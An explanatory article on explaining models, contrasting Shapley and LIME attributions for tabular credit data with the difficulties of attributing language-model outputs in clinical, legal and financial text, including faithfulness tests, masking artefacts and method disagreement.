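# Explaining language models in medicine, law and finance, and how this differs from explaining models of tabular data

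## What it means to explain a model, with a credit table as the example

Explaining a model means telling a person why a computer program that learned from data produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. The people who ask for an explanation usually have to act on the output or answer for it, such as a doctor weighing a suggested diagnosis, a lawyer relying on an answer about case law, or a lender turning down an applicant. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which are set during training so that the formula fits past examples. Some models are small enough for a person to read and understand directly. Most combine so many numbers in so many ways that nobody can trace how they produced a particular output. The field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining even these models.

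Researchers developed many of those methods on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with a fixed name and meaning for each column. In a lender's table, each row is an applicant, and the columns hold details such as income, debts and missed payments. *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis* (O'Brien Quinn, Sedky and colleagues, 2024) calls tabular data the main type of data that businesses deal with, and lists uses including loan applications, fraud detection and patient diagnosis.

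Language models process text, and they include small classifiers such as BERT, which developers adapt to jobs like sorting documents, and the large models that write answers in chat assistants. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "refinancing" might be split into "refin" and "ancing". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and calculates with these numbers. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty of explaining such models to the lack of any path through the calculation that a person could follow, and only part of it to the models' size.

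An explanation can cover one output or the whole model, and the two can differ sharply. A lender's model may depend most on missed payments across all applicants, yet reject an applicant because of debts even though that person never missed a payment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make this point about features in general, and suggest describing a whole model by explaining a small, varied selection of its individual decisions. Doctors, lawyers and refused applicants mostly need an explanation of a single output.

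### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its effect on the output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the attribution lists sneezing and headache as counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. An evidence span is a passage of the input marked, without a number, as support for an output, such as the sentence in an applicant's letter that mentions a lost job.

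A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. A lender could also point to a similar past case, such as an earlier borrower with nearly the same record who defaulted.

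The remaining kinds of explanation apply mainly to models that generate text. A cited source is a document that the model cites to support its answer, as when a legal research assistant answers a question about notice periods and cites a judgment. Its value depends on source support, meaning whether the document exists and contains what the model attributes to it. A self-explanation is a language model's written reasons for its own answer. For example, a model asked about a loan application might add that the applicant's income looks unstable because two jobs ended within a year. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats free-text reasons separately from the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but both count as self-explanations here.

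### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what made the model give its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of how explanations can be plausible without being faithful. A system answers questions about a text and highlights parts of the text as its explanation. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The explanations help users do their task better, but they are unfaithful because the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

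The same problem is more likely to arise when a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces fluent reasons for the first program's decisions. Nothing ties those reasons to the first program's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with such an explanation and takes it for the model's actual grounds. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that work on large language models also tends to favour convincing self-explanations. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model relies on something silly, a faithful explanation of it looks silly, and a reader who dismisses the explanation as a glitch will overlook a real problem with the model.

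People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore change the input and measure how the output changes. One common test, comprehensiveness, deletes the parts of the input that the explanation picks out, which should make the model's score fall a lot. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those parts, and the score should hardly fall. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model adds ten points of risk if an applicant has either a past default or an unpaid court judgment, and this applicant has both. An explanation that picks out only the default does perfectly on sufficiency, because the default alone adds the full ten points, but it fails on comprehensiveness, because the court judgment still adds them when the default is deleted. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega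 (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the term "faithful" leaves open choices about how to test it, and that whoever runs the test has to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

### LIME and SHAP

Two methods of feature attribution dominate the literature on tables, and both treat the model as a sealed box that one can run but not open. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It imitates the complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input:

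1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the columns of a table or the words of a text.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts changed or removed.
3. Run the model on every copy, and give more weight to the copies that stay closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results and report its largest coefficients.

In symbols, the last step looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

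$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the model under study, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy kept, and $\pi(z)$ the weight for closeness. The practical version also limits how many parts $g$ may use, so that the result stays readable.

To test how well LIME imitates a model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that used at most ten words for any decision, so that the right answer was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default software, which cuts each column into four ranges and draws new values from them. It proves that if the model is a plain weighted sum, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and that columns the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. It also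 finds artefacts that can mislead when the model is built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the recurring complaints about LIME.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the players. In SHAP, the players are the table's columns, and the gain is the change in the prediction.

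Suppose a lender's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from two columns, missed payments and debt ratio (debt repayments as a share of income). With no information about the applicant, the predicted risk is 20%, the average over all applicants. It is 34% with missed payments only, 26% with debt ratio only, and 46% with both. The task is to divide the 26-point rise between the two columns. If we reveal them one at a time and note how far each moves the prediction, the split depends on which comes first.

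| Order of revealing | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 34 − 20 = 14 | 46 − 34 = 12 | 26 |
| Debt ratio first | 46 − 26 = 20 | 26 − 20 = 6 | 26 |
| Average | 17 | 9 | 26 |

The order matters because the columns interact. Alone, they add 14 and 6 points, which makes 20. The other 6 points appear only when an applicant has both problems, and averaging over the two orders gives each column half of them. A column's Shapley value is this average, taken over all orders in which the columns could be added:

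$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all columns, $S$ is any group of columns that leaves out column $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the columns in $S$ are visible. The term in square brackets is what column $i$ adds to the prediction when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the columns in which exactly the columns in $S$ come before column $i$. With two columns, this fraction is always one half, so missed payments get ½(34 − 20) + ½(46 − 26) = 17. The number of groups doubles with each added column, to 1,024 for ten columns and over a billion for thirty, so software usually uses a sample of groups or shortcuts for particular types of model.

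Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only the Shapley rule has three properties together. The contributions add up exactly to the output, an absent part gets zero, and a part's contribution never shrinks when a change to the model increases that part's effect. LIME doesn't guarantee all three, and in the credit example its contributions don't add up exactly. If the full record has a weight of one and each hidden column halves the weight, the best-fitting sum starts at about 17.3 and adds 18 points for missed payments and 10 for debt ratio. Those contributions total 28 points, but the output rises by only 26. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make a LIME-style fit return the Shapley values, and this version is called Kernel SHAP.

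### What makes the credit table easy to explain

The calculation relies on several properties of tables that we can't safely assume for the words of a sentence. Debt ratio means the same thing in every row, whatever the other columns contain, so it makes sense to speak of its effect. It also makes sense to hide its value. SHAP replaces it with values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions, while a cruder method uses the column's average, which is harmless if the model is a plain weighted sum. The table also has few columns. A loan officer can take in ten numbers, but Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anybody could understand a decision from hundreds or thousands of them. Finally, each column translates into a reason that a lender can state, which matters in countries such as the United States, where the law entitles refused applicants to the principal reasons. *Explaining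 Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives one such reason as "Annual income is $32,568 less than expected."

Explaining a model of tabular data still involves choices, including what "expected" means. When *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions* replaced the overall average with values estimated from similar applicants, the size of the requested loan stopped counting against people, because similar applicants had asked for similar amounts, and income became the main reason. Lenders can also compare an applicant with someone they would approve. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022) do this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, dividing the gap between the refused applicant and an approved one by the same averaging over orders.

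The choice of comparison group can change the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most. When they kept the applicant and model the same but compared against passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27% on average, revolving credit use contributed most. They also treat balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block, because utilisation is the ratio of the other two and changing it alone would create a record that no applicant could have.

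An attribution also doesn't show that the decision was right. The 17 points for missed payments describe the lender's formula and are not evidence that 46% is a good estimate or that missed payments lead to default. A model may give utilisation a large share of the score even if utilisation adds little information about default once the payment history is known, so Sudjianto and Burakov measure a column's share of the score separately from the information it adds. Even when attributions are used only to describe the model, they are easy to misread. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines a model of heart disease in which the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients. For one of those patients, raising the age and leaving everything else alone lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP values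 for the other columns had also changed, which a plot for age alone does not show.

### What people use explanations for

People often want an explanation so that they can check an answer before acting on it. The doctor with the flu prediction can compare the listed symptoms with the patient. An evidence span or a cited source may help with this even if it played no part in the model's calculation, because the reader can check whether the answer follows from the passage.

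An explanation must meet a stricter standard when it is used to justify a decision to somebody else. A lender who tells an applicant "too many missed payments" is claiming that those missed payments led to the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues point out that without faithfulness, a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real reason was a protected characteristic, such as race.

Applicants who want to contest a refusal need to know which entries are worth disputing, and a correctly calculated attribution can fail to identify them. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries,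 even though correcting either half of the pair would remove all 4. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

A counterfactual would pick out that entry, but it guarantees approval only for the exact values it specifies. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old whose bank advises raising an account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. Saving that much takes years, and the counterfactual alone does not guarantee that the model will approve the same person at 34, or with a balance of 15,000. They propose that lenders print the limits within which the advice holds next to the advice itself. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, includes a warning that the advice holds only as long as the applicant opens no checking account.

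Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, so an implausible explanation can be the most valuable kind for them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist posts in old internet newsgroups, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist. On ordinary websites about religion, accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the newsgroup posts (89%) but higher on the websites (69%), so choosing by test accuracy alone would have meant choosing the model that was less accurate on the websites.

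In another of their experiments, 27 graduate students looked at a deliberately bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of them trusted it at first, and three trusted it after seeing which parts of the pictures it used.

Finding a fault this way also requires knowledge of the subject. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because the asthmatic patients in its training records had received the quickest treatment. An attribution would list asthma as a factor lowering the risk, and a reader without medical knowledge might see nothing wrong with that.

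## Why words in a sentence do not behave like columns in a table

Doctors write "no pneumonia" in a clinical note when they have ruled the disease out. Suppose a model reads such notes and estimates the probability that the patient has pneumonia. It gives 10% for an empty note, 10% for the word "no" alone, 90% for "pneumonia" alone and 5% for "no pneumonia". These four numbers are enough for the Shapley calculation from the credit example.

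| Order of revealing | "no" | "pneumonia" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" first | 10 − 10 = 0 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −5 |
| "pneumonia" first | 5 − 90 = −85 | 90 − 10 = 80 | −5 |
| Average | −42.5 | 37.5 | −5 |

The model handled the phrase correctly, lowering its estimate from 10% to 5%. But the attribution contains two large effects that nearly cancel. A doctor who sees "pneumonia" highlighted as strong evidence of pneumonia might well conclude that the model missed the negation.

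The arithmetic is right, but both large scores come from the 90% that the model gives to "pneumonia" alone, which nobody wrote about this patient. Hiding "no" reverses the note's meaning, whereas hiding the debt ratio in the credit table only left the lender with less information about the applicant. If we score the whole phrase as one unit, it gets −5, which matches its actual effect on the estimate.

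### Choosing the unit

A table is already divided into columns, but anyone explaining a model that reads text has to decide whether to score tokens, words, phrases or sentences. Tokens are often a poor choice because a model may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. The paper describes additions to Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. Whole words can also be too small. One of the paper's test prompts begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer". Replacing only "Palm" would probably produce a town that doesn't exist in Florida, so Captum lets users score "Palm Coast" as one unit, or group it with "FL".

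Larger units lose detail. If a sentence reports clear lungs, no pneumonia and a new heart rhythm problem, a single score for the sentence doesn't show which finding mattered. The right unit also depends on who is using the scores. A doctor checking the estimate will find the combined score of −5 for "no pneumonia" more useful. A developer testing whether the model handles negation learns more from separate scores for "no" and "pneumonia", because the large negative score for "no" shows that the word has an effect.

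### Removing a word

SHAP hides an applicant's debt ratio by replacing it with the debt ratios of other applicants. It is much less clear what should replace "no" in "no pneumonia". "Possible", "severe" and "resolving" all fit, and each sets up a different comparison. Words cannot be averaged either, because averaging the lists of numbers that represent them gives a list that represents none of them. Miglani and colleagues recommend realistic substitutes, such as another city for Palm Coast or a sample of common first names for Dave. This works when a word has obvious alternatives, as an entry in a column does. Otherwise, software usually deletes the word or replaces it with a placeholder, such as the mask token that BERT uses for a blank.

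Removing words from a sentence often produces text unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call out of distribution. Feng, Wallace and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how badly models can behave on such text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). They repeatedly removed the least important word from questions given to question-answering models, as long as the answer stayed the same. One question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across that dataset, questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. People who answered the shortened questions scored about 32 out of 100, against 81 for people who had the full ones.

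This does not mean that "did" was the real basis for the answer. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training had not taught the models to be unsure about meaningless fragments. They also found that a word's importance score can change abruptly as they remove other words. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed one word with a low score.

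Explanations that rely on out-of-distribution text also partly reflect accidents of training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Each word is scored by comparing the model's output for it with the output for the mask token. Because the mask token never appeared in the training examples, the model's output for it depends largely on factors such as the random numbers used to start training. The word's score therefore partly reflects those factors, although readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

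Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, setting the numbers that represent them to zero, blocking the rest of the model from using them, and averaging the output over substitutes proposed by another language model. They removed the same random words each way and measured the model's remaining accuracy as a sign of how normal the altered text was for the model. Accuracy was highest with the mask token and blocking. Averaging over substitutes, the nearest equivalent to what SHAP does with a column, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method.

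Removing inputs can push a model's predictions towards one answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, treat this as a fault of medical models for images, text and tables. In a table, however, one can at least fill the gap with a value that real patients have.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard tests of faithfulness also delete words, so they have the same problem. Their usual definitions come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for its original answer given the full text $x$, $r$ the words that the explanation marks, and $x\setminus r$ the text without them.

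$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small. A negative value means the model became more confident. For "no pneumonia", the model predicts with 95% probability that the patient does not have pneumonia.

| Marked word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "no" | 95 − 10 = 85 | 95 − 90 = 5 |
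| "pneumonia" | 95 − 90 = 5 | 95 − 10 = 85 |

Marking "no" scores very well on both tests, although a doctor would learn nothing from the word alone. Its sufficiency is good only because the model already gives 90% for an empty note, so marking nothing would do equally well. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) uses a rescaled version of sufficiency that corrects for this by giving a blank input a score of zero, and "no" would then score zero too.

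For longer texts, DeYoung and colleagues mark the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They repeat this with tokens in random order, because the scores mean little without a comparison. On film reviews, LIME's ranking scored 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, against 0.06 and 0.33 for a random ranking.

Broken text can distort both measures. Deleting the marked words may lower the probability because the remaining text is garbled, even if the model did not rely on those words, and a poor explanation then looks comprehensive. Keeping only the marked words may leave a fragment like Feng's "did", which looks sufficient because the model is overconfident. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the fragments with the best sufficiency. On a dataset of questions about clinical trials, these fragments made the model about 21 points more confident,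 on average, than the full text did. Even trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

Researchers still use these measures for large language models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses soft versions of both alongside other deletion tests, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations swap in a placeholder to avoid shortening the text. The results are harder to interpret for models that write text, because these models can fill gaps from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses this to explain why removing the marked sentences had a limited effect in its tests on biographies, whichever attribution method had marked them. A small fall therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't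 use the passage.

### Context, position and cost

"No fever, has pneumonia" and "no pneumonia, has fever" contain the same words but mean different things. Under the heading "Family history", "pneumonia" refers to a relative, even if the heading is many lines above. Columns also interact, as missed payments and debt ratio did in the credit example, but each column keeps its meaning. Feng and colleagues warn that highlighting words in a sentence suggests that the model adds up their effects, which misleads readers when the model combines the words in more complicated ways.

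Older text models avoided part of the difficulty by turning text into a table, with a column for each word or phrase and a count in each cell. A table of single-word counts would give the two notes about fever identical rows. Newer models can distinguish the notes, but they replace the readable columns with long lists of numbers whose individual entries have no clear meaning for people. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) describe this change in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*.

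Text has no fixed columns, so it is hard to build up a picture of the whole model from explanations of single outputs. A lender can plot the SHAP values of the debt ratio for every applicant, but the twelfth word of a clinical note may be "pneumonia" in one note and "the" in the next, so a plot for position 12 would be meaningless. Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021), who work on model risk at Wells Fargo, make this point in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*. Grouping the scores by word instead would combine the "pneumonia" of "no pneumonia" with the "pneumonia" of "admitted with pneumonia" and give an average that describes neither use.

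Gholizadeh and Zhou collected scores by word across 20,000 Yelp reviews, using a classifier that picks out bad ones. The top of the resulting list made sense, with words such as "mediocre", "pathetic" and "lackluster", which mean much the same wherever they appear. But on a scale where the top word gets 1, "outrageous" scored 0.28 with this method and 0.77 with a second method, which they applied to a neural network that imitated the classifier. The complete list is also as long as the vocabulary, while people who ask for an explanation usually want a page at most. The list can also miss the effect of absent words. A hospital form might have a column that records "fever: no", but a note that never mentions fever has no word to score.

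Text also makes exact Shapley values infeasible to compute. Twenty columns have about a million possible subsets, but a note of 500 tokens has $2^{500}$, or about $3\times10^{150}$, so the subsets have to be sampled. According to *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the SHAP library draws at most 2,048 altered copies plus two for each unit (here, a token), or up to 3,048 for this note. A model that generates text may also respond differently each time to the same input. Boyle and colleagues request ten responses to each copy, which would mean up to 30,480 responses to explain one note.

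### Information spread through the wording

An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model affects men and women differently can start with the gender column in the data table, if there is one. In a clinical note, the patient's gender may show in words like "she", "her husband" and "hysterectomy". Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, stress that text often conveys gender implicitly and through context. For their study, they needed pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, so they had to change every pronoun and every gendered word, such as "sister" or "actress".

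Attribution can hide an influence that is spread across several words. Suppose that gender moves a risk estimate by 12 points and that six words in the note each reveal it equally well. The Shapley rule gives each word two points, so none of them stands out. Deleting any one word changes nothing, because the other five still reveal the patient's gender. To see the full effect, an auditor has to recognise all six words and rewrite them together. A person's origin is harder still to isolate, since it can show in a name, a school or a turn of phrase. Tables also contain indirect clues, such as postcodes, but an auditor can check twenty columns one at a time.

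Dhaini and colleagues also found that explanations can be better for one gender than another. They tested six attribution methods on five language models, and each method's explanations differed significantly in faithfulness, stability or simplicity between sentences about men and sentences about women. The differences persisted when the models were trained only on a balanced dataset.

### When the output is text

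A credit model produces a single number, but when a model writes a paragraph, somebody must first decide which number to explain. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes two options. If the model's probabilities are available, one can measure how likely the original answer remains after a change to the input, and if only text is available, how similar the new answer is to the original.

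A single score for a whole answer can hide opposite effects. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to continue the prompt about Dave with his interests, and they scored each part of the prompt separately for golfing, hiking and cooking. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, which suggests the town had almost no influence on the list, even though its scores for golfing and hiking were the largest in magnitude of any part of the prompt.

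Wording and chance also make it harder to measure a token's influence. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which are different outputs with the same advice. A model may also word its answer differently each time, so one changed answer doesn't show that the changed input was responsible. The paper's method replaces a token with a similar one, collects many answers to both versions of the prompt, and compares their meanings. A token counts as influential only if answers differ more between the two versions than among repeated answers to the original prompt. In one illustration, the model's legal advice changed with the client's name, which should have been irrelevant.

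A model that writes text also takes its own earlier words as input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". When the model is about to write "noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict that an adjective is coming, while "black" determines which adjective. An attribution over all the text can give the French words high scores, which correctly describe the next-word prediction but do not show where the meaning came from. In Nguyen's test on 120 questions, the model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the user's question received 25%.

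An attribution that scores all the text, including the model's own earlier output, can mislead somebody looking for the cause of an error. Suppose a model summarises a patient's record and adds a drug that the record doesn't mention. The attribution may point to the preceding words of the summary, and the reader may conclude that nothing in the record prompted the mistake. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. To find out which part of the record contributed, one has to hold the earlier words of the summary fixed and score only the record. Nguyen proposes that every attribution for such a model should state which text was held fixed, which text was scored, and exactly which output and number it explains.

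### Grouping words

Scoring groups of words instead of single words takes less computation and can keep "no" together with "pneumonia". MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores whole sentences first, then splits only a few of them, usually the highest-scoring, into phrases or words. The number of altered copies is proportional to the number of units scored, so with ten copies per unit, a note of 25 sentences needs 250 copies for the first round.

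The gain in faithfulness varied between models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the effect on the output. For a small model that summarised news articles, the best version of their method scored 14.7, against 10.7 for PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text. For a larger model on the same articles, the scores were closer, at 21.3 and 20.0.

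Boyle and colleagues object that this procedure can miss important words inside a sentence with a low score. For example, the sentence "No pneumonia" would get only −5, so MExGen might never split it, and a developer would not see how much depended on "no". One version of MExGen also saves time by removing units only together with their near neighbours, so it would not test a line together with a heading far above it.

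Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets users group the words themselves. In their example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who doesn't eat raw meat to avoid a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant ones. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Fidelity here measures how closely the order of the scores matches the changes in the answer as the tool removes or restores the groups.

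In a small study, four people trained in machine learning preferred explanations with hand-drawn groups to those of MExGen and PartitionSHAP 64% of the time. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible more than that they are faithful. People may draw groups around the words they expect to matter, so CafGa displays the fidelity next to the explanation. CafGa's groups also cannot overlap. In "no fever, cough or pneumonia", the word "no" applies to three conditions but can belong to only one group, so the user has to score the whole list as a single unit to keep "no" with all three. Deleting a group can also still break a sentence, as removing "signature and only dish" does, although removing "no pneumonia" may leave a normal note.

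### Soft masking and training on masked text

Zhao and Aletras change how faithfulness tests remove words. Their method, soft masking, erases part of the list of numbers that represents each word, and the word's score determines how much. If a word scores 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps about 80% of its numbers, and the comprehensiveness test erases about 80%. Researchers don't have to choose how many top-scoring words to mark, and no word disappears completely unless its score is extreme.

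To see whether this helped, they counted how often each test rated a real attribution method's scores above random scores. The share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Guessing would give 0.5, so even the improved tests were close to chance on average. Weak attribution methods may partly explain this, since the count assumes that their scores are more faithful than random ones.

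The largest improvement was for comprehensiveness on abstracts of clinical trials, where the share doubled from 0.315 to 0.628. In one abstract, about the blood pressure drug aliskiren, the attribution method had marked many repetitions of the drug's name and of words like "from" and "in". This selection scored slightly below a random one on ordinary comprehensiveness (0.81 against 0.85) but far above it on the soft version (0.98 against 0.35). However, a half-blanked word is still not a word that the model receives in normal text. The soft version also needs the numbers inside the model, which companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally do not share.

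Another repair is to train the model on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, keeping the correct answer but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Averaged over six datasets, this raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points. The measured quality of explanations often got worse. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points to 36. Hase and colleagues do not count this against the training, because the earlier scores had benefited from the original model's confidence swinging to extremes on texts with missing words.

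Suppose that, in the pneumonia example, half of the training notes in which only "pneumonia" remains visible belong to patients who have the disease. The retrained model should then give about 50% for "pneumonia" alone instead of 90%. If the other three numbers stay the same, the scores become 17.5 for "pneumonia" and −22.5 for "no". These scores are closer to zero and are based on something the model learned, but they still have opposite signs and depend on a note that nobody wrote.

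Feng and colleagues had instead trained their models to be as unsure as possible about questions that had lost too many words. The shortest question that still produced the same answer then grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. Either kind of training produces a new model, so an explanation of that model may not apply to the one a hospital already uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building the requirement in from the start. Under its definition of faithfulness, a test is valid only if the model's training covered the kind of altered text the test uses.

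Sridhar and colleagues offer a simpler correction for models that only their developers can retrain. They leave the model unchanged and adjust the scores it gives to the possible answers, using a formula fitted so that the answer for a text with missing words matches the answer for the full text. This reduced the skew in their medical tests, which included exam questions with words replaced by a placeholder. But the formula uses only the model's output, so two altered notes that produce the same output get the same adjustment, even if one is missing "the" and the other is missing "no".

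## Which findings from tabular data hold for text

Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of explanation methods comes from experiments on tabular data. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, write that findings from machine learning in general do not transfer directly to text. They give this as a reason for their study but do not test it. If they are right, evidence from tabular credit data would be of little use to a hospital trying to explain a model that reads clinical notes.

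People use the same methods on text anyway. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people at companies and universities who had worked on explaining language models. Eight had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient methods, which use the model's internals to calculate how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their purposes. They found it hard to tell whether an explanation was any good, and explanations that made sense to them often confused their clients. Technical staff could also struggle, for example when an engineer without medical training had to interpret explanations of medical texts.

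These interviews do not show that text caused the problems, because there was no comparison group working with tables. Practitioners who mostly work with tables have problems too. Krishna, Han and colleagues surveyed 19 practitioners for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Sixteen worked with tables and only six with text, and 14 of the 19 had seen explanation methods contradict each other in their own work.

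Three findings from tabular data have counterparts in studies of text: explanation methods disagree, explanations can be better for some groups of people than for others, and simple models often predict as well as complicated ones.

### Do the methods agree with each other?

Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods) on the same outputs. They used two tables, COMPAS, which has seven columns about criminal defendants in the United States, and German Credit, which has 20 columns about loan applicants. They also used AG News, a collection of sentences that come from news articles and average about 44 words, which a model sorts into four topics.

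They first interviewed 25 data scientists to decide what counts as disagreement. Almost all the data scientists said scores from different methods are not on the same scale, so they compare the top few inputs, their order and their direction. For example, if two methods explain the same credit refusal, they might compare the four columns each method ranks as most important.

| Position | Method A | Method B |
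|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payments, raises risk | missed payments, raises risk |
| 2 | debt ratio, raises risk | debt ratio, lowers risk |
| 3 | income, lowers risk | loan size, raises risk |
| 4 | loan size, raises risk | account age, lowers risk |

Three of the four columns appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Two columns hold the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.5. Sign agreement is also 0.5, because missed payments and loan size appear in both lists with the same direction. Only missed payments match in both position and direction, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. Two other measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of all the inputs instead of the top few.

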